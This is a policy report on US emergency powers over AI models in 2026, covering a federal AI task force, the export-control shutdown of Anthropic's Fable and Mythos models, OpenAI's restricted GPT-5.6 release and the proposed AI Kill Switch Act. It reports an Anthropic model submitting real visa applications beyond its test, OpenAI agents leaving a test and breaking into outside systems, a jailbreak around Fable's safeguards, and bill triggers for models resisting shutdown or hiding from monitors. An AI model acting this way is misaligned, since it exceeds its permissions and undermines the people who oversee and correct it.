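Suppose a threat, if real, would cause $50 billion in losses, and acting now would avert half of them at a cost of $500 million. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the threat is real is above $500 million divided by $25 billion, or 2%. Officials who followed this rule would often act on threats they thought were probably false. At 3%, the expected saving is $750 million, $250 million more than the cost.

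The rule leaves out the option of waiting for evidence. Suppose the probability is 3% and a two-day test would show whether the threat is real. If officials could still avert 45% of the loss after two days, waiting would be worth about $660 million on average, compared with $250 million for acting at once. Waiting is worth more because they would pay the $500 million only if the threat were real. They should act immediately only if the delay would cut the share they could avert to less than about 18%.

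It also ignores whether officials can undo a step, as they can with a model's suspension. If the $500 million is the cost of suspending a model for a month, two days would cost about $33 million. Officials could suspend the model, run the test, and keep it suspended only if the threat was real. That would be worth about $700 million, slightly more than waiting. The $700 million is too high if customers leave for a competitor within those two days and never return.

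The third omission is the effect of repeated false alarms. If officials always acted at a probability of exactly 2%, 49 of every 50 alarms would be false, and many utilities would stop responding quickly after the first dozen. If these slower responses halved the share of the loss that a warning averts, the threshold would double to 4%.

People who worry about abuse of emergency powers have good reason to distrust the rule, since whoever chooses L can justify almost anything. If they set L at $5 trillion, for example, the threshold falls to 0.02%. Officials should therefore write down their estimates before they act, and someone outside their office should be able to read them later.

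### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

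The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the adoption of the task force's charter on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February.

CISA has no seat on the task force and was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). This is strange, because CISA would have to help the water utilities. The agency still does some AI work and contributed to the October incident guidance.

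The task force's first case was minor. During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. In response, the task force told all developers to disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

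It isn't clear what they could do about a delay. The task force discussed no new laws or rules when it met on 15 October, Stan reported, citing Bloomberg. It did assign Michael to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross are to run a group on the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed in September. The president's science advisers are to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

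At an AI task force meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Members also discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without legal risk. This was urgent because a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

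On 3 December the task force agreed deadlines with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet. The pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

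This is a reasonable amount of activity for two months, and companies at least know which official is building the reporting system. But it is still unsettled who would take charge on the night the pumps stopped. The 2016 directive still seems to be the best guide, so a utility would call CISA or the FBI, neither of which helps lead the task force.

### Intelligence agencies or civilian ones

Under the 2016 directive, the Director of National Intelligence supports the agencies that run the response. As chair of the task force, the director now leads the policy work on AI.

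There are good arguments for putting an intelligence chief in charge. Intelligence agencies know the most about foreign models and foreign attackers, they have staff on duty all night, and the NSA already decides which models are covered frontier models. Clayton is also an unusual intelligence chief because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects Clayton to let AI companies set up a body to regulate themselves, as American stockbrokers do. Nguyen proposes connecting this body to the security agencies through a national laboratory or similar research centre, which would help choose what the companies measure.

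In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues against giving intelligence agencies sole control, because once information about AI is classified, outsiders can't check the agencies' judgement, and the agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. Leicht thinks the national security risks are real and that more government control is inevitable, but wants to divide that control among intelligence and civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. One model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel testimony about a crash but doesn't regulate airlines. Leicht was glad that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's July incident, and would have trusted an "underequipped and overconfident" intelligence agency less.

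The incidents of 2026 mostly support putting a civilian agency in charge. They happened during tests at American companies, and the evidence was in those companies' own logs, so investigators did not need intelligence agencies to collect it. A civilian agency can also warn the public and industry faster. For example, 300 water utilities might need a warning within hours, and few of their employees are cleared to read classified information. The case for putting an intelligence agency in charge is much stronger if a foreign government has stolen a model's weights, or if the danger comes from a foreign laboratory that will not answer questions.

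How well a civilian-led response works depends on how capable the civilian agency is. The National Cyber Director's office has a few dozen staff and has recently lost some who worked on AI, according to Horizon Launchpad. If CISA or CAISI can't respond in the middle of the night, the NSA will end up in charge even if the plan names a civilian lead.

### States and foreign governments

States often respond first. When hackers disabled much of the city government's network in St Paul, Minnesota, in July 2025, the governor sent in the National Guard's cyber specialists. California may also hear of an AI emergency before the federal government does, because Senate Bill 53 lets a developer send its 24-hour warning to any suitable authority, such as the FBI, the state or a county sheriff. The state doesn't have to pass incident reports to the federal government, but a standing agreement to forward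 urgent ones the same day would cost almost nothing.

Information also has to travel in the other direction, and that has become harder. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding the main centre through which states and towns share cyber warnings. Trump said the new task force would reach out to groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, but the list reported by the Associated Press did not include state governments.

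Foreign governments matter because a model can easily affect other countries. OpenAI's agents compromised institutions in several parts of the world during the summer, and the company apologised for the hack of an Australian government website. Nguyen wants the companies' self-regulatory body to quickly give allies a forum, starting with organisations like Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

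Governments also grade and report incidents differently. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes Chinese guidelines of September 2025 that set four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI. China numbers such levels starting with the most severe, so if US officials called a grave incident "level 4", Chinese officials could think it minor. The European Union's voluntary code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

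Few countries are ready to exchange this information. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in exchanging risk information across borders.

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The most valuable message it could carry might be that an apparent attack was an accident. If an agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and shut down an American port, the Chinese government could say so before American officials mistook the shutdown for an act of war. Those officials would have to decide whether to believe the message, which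 would be easier if China also sent the agent's logs and a network address to block.

A call to another government also helps only if someone there answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call.

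## How the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, which no administration had done before. After it sent the order to Anthropic, two of the company's models went offline for all customers worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a similarly powerful model at officials' request. Neither case followed an established procedure, since agencies were still writing the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for at the start of the month.

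### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, through its Project Glasswing programme.

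Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it risked hurting its own business by complaining. Other companies gave similar warnings, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

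Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

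Americans in the United States were still allowed to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and a US address would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston is also a foreign person. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., so it took about seven hours at most. Anthropic's older models kept working.

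### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally does this through published rules. It can also send a single company a private notice, called an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once without public comment.

The bureau has fairly regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the letters often precede a public rule. A chip company that receives one can stop shipping to the named customer and keep selling to others. Lutnick's letter named no customer and covered all foreigners.

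He cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither provision fits the order well. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreigner, regardless of what they want the model for.

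Section 4817 requires an interagency and public notice process before officials identify a technology as emerging. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed that process.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve is-informed letters. His explanation describes the bureau's usual practice under its regulations but does not settle the lawmakers' question about the statute.

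### Whether using a model counts as an export

Under US law, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code inside the United States to someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. For example, if an American chip designer shows controlled blueprints to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, the law treats this as an export to Canada.

Suppose the same engineer asks Fable to find a mistake in a spreadsheet. She sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Lutnick's order depends on treating this exchange as a release of the model.

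In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control.

| What is controlled | Who is affected | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees, but not customers, because the weights stay on its servers | Strong: the weights are the technology itself |
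| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who can obtain them | Arguable: "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items |
| All use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful: export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of software hosted in the United States |

Lutnick chose the broadest of the three. In his letter he restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The bureau's past advice also counts against him. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have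 been necessary if the controls already covered it.

The government's best reply is probably based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access to the model starts to look like access to the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. Because distillation requires so many questions, it also supports a limit on bulk use better than a ban on one engineer's use.

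The bureau has since regulated remote access without settling these questions. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, which are physical goods the bureau already controls, the bureau did not have to decide whether an answer from a hosted model is an export.

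### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the company's complaint, which called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a company could never recover from falling behind its competitors during the shutdown.

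Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under the export control act. It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions to keep information flowing freely.

No court seems to have ruled on these arguments by early December. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and judges usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists. They sometimes make an exception if the defendant could easily do the same thing again, which Legion could plausibly argue here. For now, nothing prevents the bureau from sending another company a similar letter.

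### What the government knew on 12 June

The department did not publish its reasons, so the public case for the order comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the order was a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that the White House was also worried about Chinese access to the model.

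Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

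On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the company's first statement. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. All eight produced an equivalent demonstration. If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping Fable from foreign intelligence services would not have denied them that ability.

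These tests are good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated was not dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have achieved on harder problems. A technique that gets past safeguards shows that they don't work, even if the result is harmless, and officials were concerned about whether this one could also unlock more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to abilities unique to Mythos, but it said so after two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, and officials on 12 June did not have the benefit of that work.

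It is still unclear how much the officials had checked for themselves. When Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about Jassy's reported intervention, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, but if it already held it on 12 June, its assessment would be an odd basis for a worldwide ban.

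The claim that Anthropic refused to act matters just as much, because an order is much easier to defend if the company has turned down a reasonable request. Neither of Anthropic's two accounts mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model. The four House members asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns, and whether they had given the company the facts and a chance to respond. The answers would probably resolve the dispute.

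### How the order ended

On 12 June, Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and said the requirement would last until further notice, but he did not say what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the department on 15 June, and talks continued daily.

The department lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The permission covered a list of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and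 Fable became publicly available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Mythos came back before Fable, despite having fewer safeguards, because the two depend on different protections. Mythos is safe only if its users are trustworthy, and the government could check a short list of users. Fable is open to anyone, so it is safe only if its safeguards work, and Amazon had got around them.

To repair them, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and passes them to an older model. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols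 and standards", but the government has not published a list of conditions, so it is hard to tell whether the new classifier was enough to end the order or whether the government also required the promises.

Part of the problem in June was that nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find.

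If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first of these and probably on the second. It might score higher on ease of use, since it seems to have required little more than asking Fable to fix some code. A scale like this would have let the two sides argue about something more specific than "recklessness". Because a developer benefits from low scores, CAISI or another outside body should do the scoring.

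### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown, and had shown officials what it could do. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office then asked the company to release it only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Nobody had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6, and a source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

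OpenAI agreed and began the limited release on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos. In its announcement, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. But the company thought that cooperating was the surest way to get a wider release within weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration approved a broad release, and the public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners.

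OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and no law required it. But Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, when Lutnick's order against Anthropic was 12 days old and still in force. At the July hearing, Rep. Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

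### How well the two restrictions worked

The government issued its order to Anthropic three days after the models' release, and the models were shut down a few hours later. This is fast enough for most of the threats people worry about, and it shows that the government can stop a hosted model in an evening if it has, or claims, the legal power. The request to OpenAI came earlier in the model's life, which is even better because no customer had to give up a tool already in use.

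Checking the evidence was much slower. Anthropic said on the night of the order that weaker models could find the same flaws. CAISI could have tested that claim by giving the same code to a few public models, and might have had the first results within a weekend. Officials would still have needed to find out whether the jailbreak worked beyond Amazon's examples, but they could have used early results to judge how worried to be in the meantime. They could easily have defended a short suspension for such a test, but not a 19-day suspension with no published test and no date for a decision.

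The order was also imprecise. Officials were worried about hostile intelligence services, but the order also cut off hospitals, students and allied governments. It covered Mythos even though Amazon had found its jailbreak in Fable, so some organisations lost a tool they were using for defence. It cut off Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks, which Rozenshtein warned at the time could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A narrower order could have left Mythos with its vetted users and given Anthropic 48 hours to block the technique in Fable. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was also broad, since it kept the model from almost everyone, but it at least let some defenders start work.

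The harm from the recall is difficult to estimate. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but Fable had been public for only three days, and its customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. The recall was probably a nuisance for most of them, though it may have been more serious for Legion.

The damage to trust may be greater. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" because the same government had been loosening controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that this could harm the company's reputation whatever the outcome, according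 to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The government could lift both restrictions, and it did. This is the best argument for acting on thin evidence. If the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks said, a few days' delay could have given attackers working tools that no later order could take back, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable back on. But the argument gets weaker each time the government restricts a model, because foreign customers who expect another shutdown will start to build on something else.

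Accountability was the weakest part of both cases. The public saw the text of the Anthropic order only because Bloomberg obtained it. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, "arbitrary" and imposed after the fact. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the think tank Foundation for American Innovation published the day GPT-5.6 went to its first partners, argues that the two cases together prove the voluntary scheme is really compulsory licensing.

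The government's dealings with OpenAI were friendlier but left even less to examine. A customer can sue over an order, as Legion did, but a court has almost nothing to review when a company accepts a request. Lutnick seems to have wanted more agreement within the government before allowing a model than before banning one. According to Axios' source, he told Altman he wanted all the relevant parts of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6. The order against Anthropic went out with no interagency review.

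Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. Some critics saw it that way because the president had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against that motive, because it suggests that officials were worried about any model with these abilities. But officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution while only making a request of OpenAI, and whether that difference was fair depends largely on whether Anthropic really refused to fix the problem.

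Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the "fear mongering" of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. But he had also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited regulation, but still thought the order significantly escalated the politicisation of AI.

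Most of these faults would be easy to fix. An emergency order could include a short statement of the evidence, classified if necessary, and expire after three days unless CAISI confirmed the danger in writing. The company would then know what it had to repair, and Congress whom to question. Officials could still have switched Fable off that Friday night, but to keep it off past Monday evening, someone would have had to sign a written explanation.

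## Other legal powers to stop or restrict an AI system

Officials could have tried other laws besides export control in June 2026. Congress wrote most of them before anyone sold access to an AI model, so each covers only some emergencies.

| Power | Trigger | What officials can order | Likely time to take effect | Court review | Main doubt about using it on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Limits on transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Days | Ordinary lawsuit, though judges rarely question the emergency itself | It exempts informational materials |
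| Defense Production Act | The president decides that national defence requires it | Priority for government orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities; disclosure of information | Days to weeks | Possible, but judges usually defer on defence needs | Congress designed it to get things made, not stopped |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or the threat of war, for wired networks; a lesser emergency is enough for radio | Closure or takeover of communications facilities | Hours to days | Possible, but apparently untested for the internet | It would cut off far more than one model |
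| Court injunction | Federal or state lawyers show that someone is probably breaking the law or about to | Whatever the judge thinks will stop the violation | Hours or days for a temporary order, weeks or months for a longer one | A judge decides at the start | A dangerous ability is not in itself illegal |
| Recalls and groundings | A regulated product is defective or dangerous | Grounding, recall or an end to sales | A day or so for a grounding, often months for a contested recall | Usually afterwards | They cover the product, not the model inside it |

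### Sanctions, production orders and injunctions

IEEPA is the law behind most American sanctions, and in some ways it goes further than export control. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, which are similar to a hosted model. But the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of an IEEPA ban on the video app TikTok, partly because its users' videos were informational materials.

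A model's answers look rather similar. The Treasury's best reply may be that the exemption covers only material that already exists, and a model generates its answers on request. That reply wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the weights exist in full before anyone downloads them.

IEEPA also requires a foreign connection, so it would be hard to use against an American attacking American water utilities with an American model. A 2019 order based on IEEPA is better suited to foreign software. The Commerce Department used it in June 2024 to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, but let the company keep updating existing customers' software until late September. The department could probably block a Chinese company's hosted model in the same way, but it would have to act faster in an emergency.

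The government can use the Defense Production Act to make a company supply something. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026). In an AI emergency, the president might use the Act to give defenders priority for computing power. An order to stop running a model would be much harder to justify, although officials could try to present it as allocating the model's computers to another use.

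Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, sometimes called an internet kill switch, lets the president close wired communications facilities only in a war or under threat of one. It isn't clear that a data centre counts as such a facility. If the president instead closed the fibre-optic cables through which users mostly reach a data centre, every bank and hospital with software in that building would go offline too.

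An injunction is more precise, because a judge can order one company to stop doing one thing. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day, without hearing the other side if necessary, but such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days. It can be hard to find a law that the company is breaking. The federal hacking statute, for example, mostly punishes intentional intrusion, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A state attorney general might argue that a dangerous model is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that threaten a community's health or safety. A judge would be more likely to accept that argument once a model had done some damage.

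### Why recalls stop at the product

Some agencies can act quickly on dangerous products. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded similar aircraft the next day. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, cites food, toy and car recalls as precedents for a power to turn off AI.

But Congress gave these agencies power over particular products. NHTSA covers vehicles and their equipment. The Food and Drug Administration covers software intended to diagnose or treat disease, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission covers consumer "articles," which may not include software sold on its own.

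Suppose one model reads scans in a hospital, controls a car's braking and answers questions in a general chatbot. If it starts making dangerous mistakes, the FDA can act on the scanning product and NHTSA can act on the car. Neither agency can order the developer to withdraw the model, and the chatbot may have no safety regulator. The agencies might also treat the two failures as unrelated, because each sees only the product it regulates.

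### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to create a shutdown power on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. His co-sponsor was Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI incident reporting bill. Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to keep a shutdown mechanism if it

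- operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices,
- offers that system to others, and
- earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

A covered company would need to be able to stop the model running, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. CISA would have 90 days to write the rules and would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems each year. Without a revision, a start-up that released the world's most capable model in March 2027 would be exempt until January 2028, because it would have no revenue from the previous year.

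The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to use the mechanism. The secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The model must have done at least one of the following:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down,
- hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism,
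- done something its developer or operator did not intend that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage, or
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The secretary could act only after a model had done something on the list, even if CAISI had already found that the new model could disable pump controllers. Supporters describe a broader power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only in a passage on what CISA should consider when it writes the rules.

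The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the problems with Anthropic's models in June, but the bill might have covered neither. The break-in began during a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. CISA could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a decent argument that the exclusion applies. In the June case, Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in Fable's safeguards, but nobody had reported an incident of the kinds the bill lists.

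The loss-of-control trigger, on the other hand, is very broad because it requires no harm. An airline's AI booking agent that loosened one of its own safety restrictions to finish a task might qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Lieu says the government would "restrict first" and shut a model down only if nothing less would work, but the text only requires CISA to consider this graduated approach when it writes the rules.

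After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance, and the secretary would report to Congress. The order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

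The bill would set fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers, so a company would rarely profit from ignoring such an order.

By 19 October the bill had 12 co-sponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that in late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when Lieu joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority.

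### Whether an attacker could use the switch

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, calls the mandated switch a backdoor. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The piece argues that attackers would look for a way to trigger an AI shutdown, and could then disable the banks, power grids and water systems that depend on the model. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also warns of new risks to infrastructure, and recommends rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead.

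The comparison with the Clipper Chip is loose. As the CyberScoop piece concedes, the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Under Lieu's bill, the government would also send an order for the company to carry out, rather than hold a key itself. Developers that host their own models can already carry out such an order, as Anthropic showed in June, so for them the bill would add little that an attacker could exploit.

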